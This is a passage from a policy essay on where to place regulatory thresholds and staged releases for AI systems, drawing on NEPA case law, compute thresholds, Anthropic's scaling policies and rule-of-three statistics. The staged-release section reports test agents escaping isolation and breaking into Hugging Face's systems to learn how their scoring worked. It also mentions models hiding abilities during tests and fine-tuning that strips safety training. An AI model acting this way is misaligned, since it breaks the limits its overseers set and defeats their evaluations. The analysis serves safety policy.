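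### Is a sharp line arbitrary?

Speed limits and ages of majority draw sharp lines where risk and maturity change gradually. A driver at 51 kilometres an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 49, and nobody becomes wiser the moment they turn eighteen. These rules therefore misjudge many individuals, including some seventeen-year-olds who would vote more thoughtfully than their parents. Countries keep the age limit anyway because having officials examine each person's judgement instead would be expensive and easy to abuse.

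Picking an arbitrary number from a justified range is harmless as long as everyone knows the number in advance, but an arbitrary range would be a problem. Nobody can show that 50 is a better speed limit than 51 for a town street, but stopping distances and pedestrian deaths are good evidence that 50 is better than 150. Similarly, the self-torturer loses nothing that matters by stopping at 300 instead of 301, but loses a great deal by stopping at 900.

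For AI assistants, the range of possible thresholds is poorly supported. Nobody has data comparable to cars' stopping distances to show whether heavy reliance becomes dangerous at 50 million people, at a billion or at all. At present, the best argument for a particular figure is usually that it leaves time to examine the effects before the options narrow, which is a weaker argument than evidence of danger.

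A weaker argument may be enough, though, because reaching a checkpoint has milder consequences than breaking a speed limit. The driver at 51 has committed an offence, while a developer that reaches a checkpoint has to produce an assessment. If the checkpoint is slightly misplaced, the assessment comes somewhat early or late. Misplacing a gate has more serious consequences, so a regulator should have better evidence for where it puts a gate than for where it puts a simple checkpoint.

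### How American courts looked for the moment

The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement of environmental effects for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". The statement is a checkpoint rather than a gate, because an agency that has written an adequate one may still go ahead with a harmful project. It is fairly clear when the statement is due for a dam or a road, but not for a long research programme.

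The Atomic Energy Commission was developing a fast breeder reactor, which turns common uranium-238 into plutonium that other reactors can use as fuel. It had built experimental breeders in the 1950s, made this design a priority by 1967 and published a ten-volume plan in 1968. In 1971 President Nixon set 1980 as the target for a successful demonstration. Annual funding rose from $90.3 million in fiscal year 1971 to $130 million in fiscal year 1972, and the commission expected future spending to exceed $2 billion. It predicted that breeders would generate as much power by 2000 as all the country's plants could in the early 1970s.

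The commission agreed to write a statement for each major test facility and demonstration plant but refused to write one for the whole programme, which it said would require looking into a "crystal ball". The trial court accepted this. According to the *Environmental Law Reporter*'s summary of the 1972 ruling, the duty to write a statement would arise only when the commission built a demonstration plant, and it could consider alternatives then.

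The appeals court in Washington reversed that ruling in 1973. In *Scientists' Institute for Public Information v. Atomic Energy Commission*, Judge Skelly Wright held that the commission had to write a statement on the whole programme at once. He weighed the size of the investment, the disputed effects of using breeders widely, how fast the technology was moving from science to industry, and the likelihood that the spending would restrict later alternatives. Once a technology is commercially ready, he reasoned, the money already invested in it "acts to compel" its use, so an assessment at that stage would come too late to be balanced fairly against the benefits. He did not let the commission avoid writing a statement because it required forecasting, though he did not expect it to predict the effects of reactors in 2000 as precisely as another agency might predict traffic on a new road.

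The same court then applied four questions to a dispute about coal:

1. How likely is the agency to go ahead with a programme, and how soon?
2. How much useful information is already available about its effects and the alternatives?
3. Is the agency making irretrievable commitments in the meantime?
4. How severe would the effects be?

The second and third questions turn Collingridge's dilemma into a legal test.

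The coal case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976). Environmental groups wanted one statement on coal development across parts of Wyoming, Montana and the two Dakotas. The government had studied the region several times but had never proposed a plan for it, and all its proposals were either local or national. The justices rejected the four-question balancing test. They held that the act already sets when a statement is due, which is when an agency makes a recommendation or report on a proposal. They feared that a balancing test would leave agencies unsure of their duties, involve judges in daily administration and produce statements on projects that never happened. They accepted that several pending proposals with cumulative effects may need a single statement, but left agencies to define the region unless they acted arbitrarily.

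Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented from the part of the ruling about timing, which he thought barred courts from acting until it was too late for an adequate remedy. He believed the four questions would have covered only a few clear cases and left officials free to discuss ideas without writing a statement on each one. The *Environmental Law Reporter*'s *NEPA Off the Top* (1976) also questions the Court's confidence that the wording was clear, since earlier courts had needed to add so much interpretation to it. Three years later, the Supreme Court also rejected one of the grounds for Wright's decision. He had treated the commission's yearly budget requests as proposals for legislation, but Justice Brennan's opinion in *Andrus v. Sierra Club* (1979) holds that requests for appropriations need no statement.

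Both positions have a serious weakness. A formal proposal is easy to recognise, but the agency decides whether to make one. It can approve one mine after another and never propose to develop a region, just as an AI developer can reach a billion users without ever proposing to. Wright's approach can catch a programme earlier, but nobody knows for certain that a statement is due until a judge has weighed all the factors.

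A numerical trigger could avoid much of this. The regulator would weigh likelihood, information, commitment and severity once, when it chose the number, and afterwards would only have to check whether that number had been reached. Some AI laws already use training-compute thresholds in roughly this way.

Federal appeals courts later considered when a commitment occurs, which counting does not settle, in cases about oil and gas leases in national forests. If a lease lets the government forbid all activity on the surface, the government gives up little by signing, and the full assessment can wait. If the lease gives away that power, the commitment occurs at signing, before any drilling or visible damage.

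The European Union's directive on the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms relies more on observation than on prediction. Under its "step-by-step" principle, developers gradually reduce containment and increase the scale of release, taking each new step only if their evaluation of the earlier ones indicates that they can. A modified plant might go from a greenhouse to a small field trial, then to larger trials, and only then to the market. Evidence from each step informs the next decision, which is impossible with a single statement at the start. But a one-season trial provides little evidence about the tenth season. Someone also has to define the steps for an AI assistant, because its deployment has no ready-made stages like the greenhouse and the field.

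### What makes a good line

A good limit is one that people can predict use will reach. A count made months afterwards can support a penalty, but it comes too late for a decision at the limit. The developer therefore has to give notice early enough for an assessment to finish before use reaches the limit. If use is growing by 20 percent a month, notice at half the limit leaves just under four months. At the same growth rate, a year-long study would require notice at about a ninth of the limit.

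The checkpoint should also come before money or contracts start to make refusal impractical. The breeder programme and the forest leases show that this can happen long before any harm.

Third, a developer should not be able to avoid the threshold by splitting one step into several. A rule applied to each product separately encourages companies to split their work into more products. The Supreme Court faced this problem in the coal case, where each mine was approved separately but the effects accumulated across the region.

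Finally, the assessment should be rare. If reviewers see a new file every week, they will soon adopt a standard form and stop reading closely. A rare assessment can involve senior people and outside experts, and can have a real possibility of refusal. This is in tension with placing checkpoints early, because a regulator that wants to be sure its assessment comes before every commitment will be tempted to set many checkpoints.

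### One line for an assistant that acts

Suppose a regulator requires a report from an independent assessor before a developer gives more than, say, 100 million people an assistant that can send messages or spend money without their approving each action. The report must cover errors, fraud and the damage that one fault could do across many accounts at once.

The rule does well on the first test because it counts people who have access to the feature rather than people who use it. OpenAI could switch on a new feature for all of ChatGPT's users in a day, and a count of actual users would then pass the limit before anyone could react. Access overstates exposure, because many people will never try the feature, but the developer controls access and can't cross the limit by accident.

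A weakness of a checkpoint at 100 million users is that commitments can be made before it is reached. A developer might sign a three-year deal to build the assistant into a phone long before the feature has that many users. Switching the feature off would then mean breaking a contract. The forest leases suggest that the developer could sign the deal but keep the right to withhold the feature until the assessor has reported, and the regulator could require that clause. Households and small firms also come to rely on an assistant that pays their bills, and no clause can prevent that. If even 50 million people would find it very hard to go back, a threshold of 100 million is too high.

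The most serious weakness is that a company could avoid the rule by splitting its users across products. It could offer three assistants under different names, each with 90 million users, or supply the same model to partners who each count their own customers. The rule would have to add up the users of everything that runs on one developer's models, and count users of each product separately unless the developer can show that they overlap. A company could also get around the definition by asking users to tap once each morning to approve the day's messages, without showing them any. "Approving each action" would have to mean that the person sees the message or the amount first. Somebody will have to keep revising the definition as companies look for ways around it.

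The assessment would at least be rare, because only a handful of developers are likely to approach 100 million users with such a feature, and each would pass that threshold only once. By comparison, a checkpoint at every model update could be needed weekly, judging by the gap between the last two versions of GPT Sol.

The line also misses a good deal, including people who take an assistant's advice on every important matter but personally approve each message. If the worry is that people slowly stop checking what they read, this is the wrong line, however well it does on the four tests.

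### Stopping just below the line, and false assurance

Some companies will stop at 99 million users to avoid the assessment. If they do, the regulator has achieved part of its aim, because fewer people have a product that nobody has independently assessed. But a company can still increase the risk without adding users. For example, giving the same 99 million people an assistant with access to their savings as well as their current accounts could add more risk than another ten million users would.

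The total number of accounts can also grow large while each company stays small. If twelve developers each stopped at 99 million, almost 1.2 billion accounts would have the feature, and no assessor would have examined any of the deployments. This may be tolerable for a harm confined to each company's own users, such as a faulty payment. But an accumulative risk depends on the total, which a limit on each company does not control. The regulator would also need to track the combined number, and accept that the developer whose growth pushes it too high may be no more responsible than the others.

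A threshold of 100 million users also affects competition. A large developer can spread the cost of an assessment over many customers, while a small one approaching the threshold for the first time may find it a burden. If developers stay just below the threshold, that is partly a sign that the assessment costs too much for what it finds. Lighter reporting at, say, 25 and 50 million users would make the final step less abrupt, although each extra report makes the process more routine.

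False assurance is harder to deal with than evasion because it arises when a developer passes the checkpoint. The developer will advertise the fact, and customers may take it as proof that the product is safe. Yet assessors could do their work perfectly and still approve a product with a serious fault. Suppose a fault causes a disastrous loss for one user in 100 million each month. With 50 million users, there would be about one case every two months, which assessors could easily put down to chance. With 1.2 billion users, there would be about 12 cases a month.

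The regulator can reduce the problem by requiring assessors to list the harms they could not have detected and why, such as too few users or too little time. It can also follow the step-by-step principle and approve only the next stage, so that passing at 100 million users does not permit expansion to a billion. Customers may still hear only that the product passed. The developer's own staff may also relax and leave for the next official assessment a worrying pattern they would once have investigated themselves. A checkpoint with that effect could leave users less safe than having no checkpoint, particularly where the developer's own checks were good.

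## Choosing what to increase in stages

A developer can still increase the risk in other ways when the number of users is capped, so a regulator has to choose which quantity to limit in a stage before setting the limit. There are seven main candidates.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Risk it tracks | How people can get round the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations in the training run | New abilities, before anyone has used the model | Train more efficiently, or let the model work longer on each answer |
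| Number of users | People with access, or uses, over a stated period | Rare faults, shared failures and dependence | Split users among products or partners |
| Kind of user | Checks on identity, employer and purpose | Deliberate misuse | Borrow, buy or steal a vetted account |
| Permissions and tools | A list of what the system can read, change, send or spend | Accidents, and agents that attackers have hijacked | Combine permitted tools to do what no single tool allows |
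| Length of unsupervised work | Actions or hours between human checks | Harmful plans made up of harmless-looking steps | Bundle many steps into one action, or pass work between agents |
| Fields of use | The declared purpose, compared with a sample of real requests | Costly errors in places such as hospitals and power grids | Sell a general assistant and let users take it into the field |
| Form of access | What the developer can still monitor, change or withdraw | Loss of control after release | Steal the weights, or retrain the model through a paid interface |

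The best quantity to increase in stages depends on the danger. Training compute is nearly useless for tracking the risk that people slowly stop checking what they read, because a modest model can have a billion users. If the concern is that a model helps attackers, the number of users is a poor guide, because one capable attacker may be enough to cause the harm.

### Training compute

Training compute is the only one of the seven that a developer can work out before the model exists. It is measured in floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, gives a common rule of thumb, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is well above the threshold of 10²⁵, beyond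 which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities.

The presumption is getting less reliable. Osogami points out that much of the reasoning ability of recent systems comes from inference, the computing a model does while it works on a task. A developer can train a model below the threshold and then raise its ability by letting it search through many possible answers. Training methods also improve, so the same compute produces more ability each year. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) therefore recommend using compute to set the minimum precautions, never the maximum.

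Osogami thinks the obvious fix, counting inference as well as training, would fail for advanced agents. Researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference than about how it grows with training. Several people can run the same agent in parallel without knowing about one another, which raises the chance that one copy finds a harmful shortcut. An agent can also store the results of one run and use them in the next, so it is unclear where a run ends. If the agent keeps learning as it works, training and inference are no longer separate.

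### Testing after each multiple of compute

Compute can also set the timing of tests during training. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues use the term "responsible capability scaling" for a plan that defines rising levels of risk and a stricter response at each one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, produced the original example. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks have since served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, so Anthropic's testing intervals have had wide influence.

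In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute accounts for better methods, so it doubles if a new technique produces a model that would once have needed twice the computing power. Anthropic planned to track it through measured performance, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

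Anthropic paired the fourfold testing interval with a sixfold safety buffer. If a model would become dangerous at 6 units of effective compute, Anthropic would design its warning test to trip at 1 unit. In the worst case, the company tests the model just below 1 unit, sees no warning, and tests again just below 4 units, where the test trips. Effective compute could still grow by half before the model became dangerous, so training could continue while the evaluators finished their work. If the warning proved right and the safeguards for the next level were not ready, Anthropic would pause training.

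A finished model can also gain abilities with very little extra training, for instance through better prompts, fine-tuning or access to new tools, so Anthropic promised to test every three months as well. A reader commenting under *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* found the policy ambiguous about whether this schedule also applied during training, if three months passed before compute had quadrupled.

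| Version | Compute rule | Time rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Test after each fourfold increase, even during training | Test every three months |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full assessment after a fourfold increase since the last one | Full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements |
| 3.0, February 2026 | None | Publish a report on risks every three to six months |

The three-month rule proved hard to follow in the first year. In its online log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one domain the company had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

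Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced routine full testing with a preliminary check. A model needed a full assessment only if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive one. Six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements also counted as notable. Anthropic used calendar time for these improvements because it had no better measure of their effect. It said it had lengthened the interval from three months because the shorter one had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It also dropped the fixed buffer, because the science of testing could not support a precise figure.

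Those are good reasons, and a company that hides its failures would not have published them. Even so, each change gave Anthropic more room.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the unconditional pledge to pause and no longer ties testing to a multiple of compute. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and on any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks. If it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a discussion of what has changed. When it decides that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish such a discussion. A later version of the policy keeps the same reporting interval and adds that each report must describe the situation as it stood no more than 30 days before publication.

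Unlike a fixed schedule, a compute multiple triggers checks more often when progress speeds up. In the later version's example, effective compute grows ninefold in a year, threefold from more computing power and threefold from better methods. At that rate it quadruples in about seven and a half months. If progress ran twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and quadruple in under four months. The old compute rule would then require tests twice as often, without anyone amending it. Under a six-month schedule, effective compute could grow ninefold between reports, which is more than the old buffer. The extra discussions of much more capable models partly address this, but Anthropic decides which models are capable enough to need one.

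Outsiders can check a reporting deadline more easily than a compute threshold, because they can see whether a report appeared on time, while only the developer knows when effective compute has quadrupled.

### Who uses the system, and for what

After releasing a model, a developer can still limit its spread by not taking on new customers. Under its 2023 policy, if Anthropic found that a model in service was more capable than tests had shown, it would stop supplying new customers and examine how existing ones used the model. It expected that it would rarely have to withdraw the model altogether. The company also wanted its contracts to require the same or similar safety measures from distributors, since they bring in users the developer never deals with.

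Limiting who can use a system makes sense when an ability is both useful and dangerous. Anthropic gave the example of a model that has hazardous knowledge of biology but could also help cancer research. Anthropic might give such a model to a small group of vetted researchers whose institutions had strong security. Toh and Jain propose extending this idea to all AI systems through three tiers of access. Anyone could use small models for learning, even anonymously. Researchers and businesses would use stronger models, and would have to register and identify themselves as capability rose. Only vetted organisations would get the most capable systems, and the provider would log their activity.

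Toh and Jain propose placing each system in the highest tier indicated by any one of four factors: its capability, autonomy, field or purpose. A developer couldn't move a frontier model into the open tier by selling it as a homework helper. The proposal is untested, and a strict version could deny students a model that is harmless for nearly everything they would ask.

Limits on fields of use are hard to apply to a general assistant. A developer may never offer its assistant for medicine, but a nurse can still ask it about a dose. Software that sorts requests by topic will catch the question but can't distinguish a nurse from a novelist or a worried parent. These limits work better when entering the field requires a visible step, such as connecting the system to patient records or to the controls of a power station.

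Vetting also affects what developers can learn from a trial. Security engineers will find and report faults that most customers would miss, but developers will learn little from them about how a teenager will use the same assistant for companionship. A successful trial with vetted users is therefore weak evidence for opening a product to everyone.

### What an agent may do, and for how long

Permissions are among the easier limits to enforce, because someone has to grant them. An assistant with read-only access to a mailbox can't send mail from it. Combinations of permissions are harder to control, because an agent that can run code and reach the internet may be able to build a tool that nobody gave it. A short list of approved tools can therefore understate what the agent can do.

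Toh and Jain combine tools and time in a scale of autonomy from 0 to 4. At 0 the system only responds to prompts. At 1 it uses tools within a single turn, and a person confirms what it does. At 2 it carries out longer plans with human checkpoints. At 3 it works for extended periods with authority to act outside the conversation. At 4 it can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed. Levels 3 and 4 count towards placing a system in the strictest tier, even if its test scores would put it lower.

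Osogami would directly limit how many actions an agent can take without supervision. He argues that developers can recognise and exclude a single harmful action, but that nobody can guarantee the safety of a sequence of thousands or millions of actions that an agent has optimised towards a goal. In the simplest form of his rule, agents may take *T* actions in a row once people know that sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk. For example, agents with a long record of safely taking 99 actions in a row could try 100.

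This resembles the self-torturer's problem, because 101 actions are hardly different from 100, but here each step requires new evidence. Osogami infers only that the new length has "low" risk, and a further step requires knowing that the risk is "very low". Agents would have to build up a record at 100 actions before anyone let them try 101. If a regulator didn't require that record, the same reasoning would lead to a million actions in imperceptible steps.

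Counting actions avoids the need to observe everything the agent affects, but it requires a definition of an action. Sending one message is an action, and so is starting a program that sends 10,000. A clean record may also prove little, as Osogami's own examples suggest, because an agent might recognise a test and behave well, or behave well until a set date.

### From a hosted service to published weights

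A developer that hosts a model can monitor and slow its use, cut off a customer, improve the safeguards or close the service. The developer loses some of this control with each wider form of access. A customer who can fine-tune a model through an API has more control over it than one who can only type questions. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's protections by fine-tuning it this way. The host could at least detect such an attempt and revoke access.

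Publishing a model's weights has to be the last stage of a staged plan, if it belongs in one at all, because no host can intervene afterward. Toh and Jain cite a team that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model with published weights, for less than $200 of computing. Anthropic's 2023 policy required experts to attack a high-risk model in every form the company planned to offer, and the company doubted that a model with published weights could pass.

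### Three staged releases

The best-known early example is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce convincing false text, so it first published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It published versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. In its November post, *GPT-2: 1.5B Release*, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

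OpenAI released GPT-2 in increasingly powerful versions, and anyone could download each one. It could not take a version back, but it could withhold the next. Even this gave it only partial control, because in August 2019 two recent computer science graduates published their own model, built to match the largest GPT-2.

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview by kind of user, offering it to selected partners from April 2026. This decision was far easier to reverse than the stages of GPT-2's release, because Anthropic could end a partner's access and no partner needed a copy of the weights.

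OpenAI limited both who could use GPT-6 Astra at first and who could use its full cyber capabilities. It was the first model the company had classed at the "Critical" level of cyber risk. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT subscribers and API customers were to follow "over the coming days". According to Axios, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

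Restricting the model's cyber functions gave more protection than initially limiting who could use it. A few days of access for selected organisations may reveal an obvious fault or an easy way past the safeguards, but not a harm that takes months to appear. The restriction on cyber functions remained after the wider release. However, it depends on the model refusing requests and on filters working, so anyone who gets around them can use some of the functions OpenAI restricted.

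### Why the first stage lies inside the company

All three rollouts began with a decision to give people outside the company access to a model. By then the model may have been running inside the company for weeks, where it can already do harm. Anthropic's 2023 policy included the risks of possessing a model, such as theft of its weights or its escape during internal use. The 2026 rewrite adds the risk of sabotage. An AI system that does much of a company's research could interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

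The clearest case so far is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 11–13 July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test's scoring worked.

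This happened during an evaluation, before any release, so the count under a rule based on the number of users would have been zero. The limits that mattered were on the agents' routes to the outside, their ability to communicate, and how long they could work before a person checked. Capping how long each agent could work would not have been enough by itself, because hundreds of agents could share a task.

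According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and reporting by Axios, the company afterwards paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all disclosed cases since July in which models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Some models went online and intruded on websites, so far without significant consequences. An internal stage therefore needs its own limits before the first test that gives a model tools.

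Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed legally requiring companies to assess the risks of a frontier model before they train it or deploy it internally (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes a second proposal, under which companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, in which staff can use a new model for security and alignment work (making models act as people intend) as soon as the company approves it for internal use, but have to wait before using it to make AI more capable.

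That limits the field of use inside the company, targeting the use most likely to speed up everything else. Two weeks is short, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell safety research from capability research. For example, a better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning could serve both.

### Releasing early or holding back

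The case for moving early starts with how little anyone knows about AI's risks. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares AI with nuclear power, where regulators estimate the probability of a few specific accidents that would damage a reactor's core. The possible harms from AI are much broader, and the most serious involve systems that don't exist yet. Mature methods for managing these risks could take decades to develop, so Karnofsky considers it unrealistic to delay either AI or its regulation until they are ready.

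Karnofsky recommends that companies publish rough safety commitments early, try them and revise them often, as software firms do with products. His argument is about safety practices and does not show that companies should release AI models early. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

The history of Anthropic's testing intervals gives him some support, since the company would have had trouble learning from a desk study that a three-month cycle led to rushed tests. It also shows the danger that a company revising its own rules can weaken them each time and present the changes as lessons learned. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria from established risk management. Anthropic came first with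 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so immature science explains only part of the shortfall.

The scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Karnofsky would also expect early drafts to score low. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they settle the open questions. That is a fair test if someone also records whether each revision made the framework stricter or looser.

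A similar argument for releasing models early is that a small release shows how people actually use a system while the developer can still change it easily. Stelling and colleagues explain why learning from experience may work less well for AI than in older industries. Some harms could be irreversible or global, leaving no chance to try again. Abilities may improve suddenly, before safeguards exist, and a model might conceal its abilities during testing. Competition also rewards companies for moving on before they have studied the results.

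The strength of these objections depends on what the developer increases. Letting 10,000 more people use a hosted chat assistant is easy to reverse and may teach the developer something. Publishing a model's weights is hard to reverse, so the developer has to do its learning beforehand. Giving an agent internet access falls somewhere in between. Slow harms are a problem for both sides, because neither a short early release nor keeping the model in the laboratory will reveal them.

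In November 2026 Anthropic chose to delay some of its work on frontier models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, sets out the reasons. Mathur reports that Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and reassigned more than 100 people to safety work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Business Today adds that smaller-scale research continues, and that Anthropic has put off the general release of some frontier models until it can better detect and prevent misuse. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the pause more broadly, as covering new advanced models.

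A developer can hold a model back and still try out safety practices early. Anthropic is delaying its next model while it experiments with a 14-day wait, though nobody has yet shown that 14 days is the right length. If the wait proves too short, the company can lengthen it without recalling anything.

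## Setting the size and length of each stage

Anthropic chose its 14-day wait by judgement, but arithmetic can replace part of that judgement. A developer that knows how many uses have passed without serious harm can work out how much harm the next stage might cause. If it also knows how long a harm takes to appear, it can work out how long to wait.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose people have used a system *n* times without a serious event. The chance of such an event in a single use, *p*, may still be above zero. If the uses are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on another, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high *p* would make a clean record very unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would have given the record less than a 5 percent chance. The highest value left satisfies

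(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their series of keyhole operations, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). A hundred operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of up to 3 percent. The 3 comes from accepting a 5 percent chance of being misled by a run without deaths, and accepting only a 1 percent chance requires 4.6 instead.

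After *n* uses without a serious event, the highest plausible rate of such events is 3/*n*, or three in a million after one million uses. If the next stage has *k* times as many uses, the expected number of serious events at that rate is *kn* × 3/*n*, or 3*k*. This number depends only on *k*, so a tenfold step risks about 30 serious events whether the company has had a thousand clean uses or a billion.

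| Step factor | Uses in the next stage, after one million clean uses | Serious events that the record cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 3 |
| 10 | 10 million | 30 |
| 100 | 100 million | 300 |
| 10,000 | 10 billion | 30,000 |

The last row is realistic for a large assistant. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would reach ten billion uses in a week if each sent a little over eight messages. A developer could instead make the same increase in four tenfold steps, with a risk of about 30 events at each step and four chances to stop.

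A regulator can also work backwards, dividing the number of events it would tolerate by three to get the largest step factor. Tolerating 30 mistaken payments would allow a tenfold step, while tolerating only three cases of some worse harm would mean the next stage could be no larger than the last.

These figures are upper bounds, and most products will do better. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that 95 percent bounds can backfire when people reuse them in later predictions or decisions, and recommends using everything known about the risk. For example, someone who starts by treating every rate as equally likely would expect about *k* events in the next stage, not 3*k*. They would still see only an even chance of completing another stage of the same size without an event, and a one in eleven chance for a stage ten times as large. *Estimating Risk when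 Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding up the upper bounds for several harms exaggerates the risk further, because the harms are unlikely to all be at their worst plausible rates.

### Planning only as far as the next stage

Engineers working on self-driving cars already face this problem. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it is no more deadly than the average American driver. This is the rule of three again, since American drivers cover roughly 100 million miles for each death. No developer can drive that far before putting cars on public roads.

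Bishop and colleagues therefore ask the more modest question of how much further the cars can drive, given the record so far, before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit. They call that distance the "confidence horizon". Each mile without a mishap extends it, but a growing fleet uses it up faster. If the horizon is one million miles and each car drives 10,000 miles a year, a fleet of 100 cars can run for a year, and a fleet of 1,000 for only about five weeks. A regulator can therefore control the risk by setting how fast the fleet grows.

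*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes the same approach for aircraft. A new type might make about a thousand test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 series had flown more than 62 million flights. A thousand flights cannot support a prediction for the type's whole life, but together with evidence about how the manufacturer built the software, they may support one for the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. Flights in those months then provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

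Evidence from outside the record can shorten the process. In Bishop and colleagues' example, the required distance falls from 275 million miles to 69 million if the assessor starts out 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than the target. That much confidence is hard to justify for systems that rely on machine learning, including AI assistants, because the established ways of checking conventional software do not work well on them.

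### When harm takes months to appear

The step factor matters mainly because harm often appears too late for a developer to stop as soon as it happens. If use of a system doubles every 30 days and a harm takes 180 days to show, exposure will have doubled six times, or grown 64-fold, by the time the first users show signs of harm.

If use doubles every 30 days and harm takes 180 days to appear, only one use in 64 is old enough to have revealed it. A developer with one million uses and no reported harm therefore has 15,625 informative uses, which puts the ceiling on the rate of harm at about one event in 5,200 uses, not one in 333,000. A tenfold step could bring about 1,900 events instead of 30. For a step that multiplies use by *k*, the ceiling on the number of events in the next stage is 3*k* × 2^(*D*/*T*), where *D* is the delay before harm appears and *T* is the doubling time. Stopping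 at the first sign of harm would not undo earlier exposure. For every case that has appeared by then, about 63 more will appear later, unless someone can still help the people already affected.

A stage therefore has to last at least as long as the delay plus the time needed to collect enough uses and study them. Suppose a developer wants evidence from 30 days of use, and the harm takes 180 days to show. If the developer holds the number of users steady, it can judge those 30 days on day 210 at the earliest. It would learn almost nothing about this harm from a 180-day stage. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's 14-day wait can catch only problems that appear within 14 days.

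A developer can also keep growth slow. If use doubles every 180 days and harm takes that long to show, exposure only doubles before the first sign of harm. ChatGPT's user base has recently grown more slowly than that, increasing 2.4-fold over eighteen months, or about 34 percent every six months. New features are more of a concern because exposure to one can reach its maximum at launch, before any delayed harm could show.

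Four tenfold steps of 210 days each would take more than two years, and the developer would probably replace the model many times in that period. The developer could shorten the wait by watching for earlier warning signs, much as developers of self-driving cars count near misses and the times a human driver has to take over. These signs help only if they reliably precede the harm. If people open the sources behind an assistant's answers less often, for instance, they may be checking less, or the answers may have become more accurate.

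A clean record is also weaker evidence when some harms go unreported. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly investigators looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. If users report only one serious event in ten, the effective number of uses falls tenfold and the ceiling on the event rate rises from 3/*n* to 30/*n*. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, guidance from drug regulators explicitly advises against using voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is. A developer that relies on user complaints to estimate how often its system causes harm has much the same problem.

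### Looking at the data more than once

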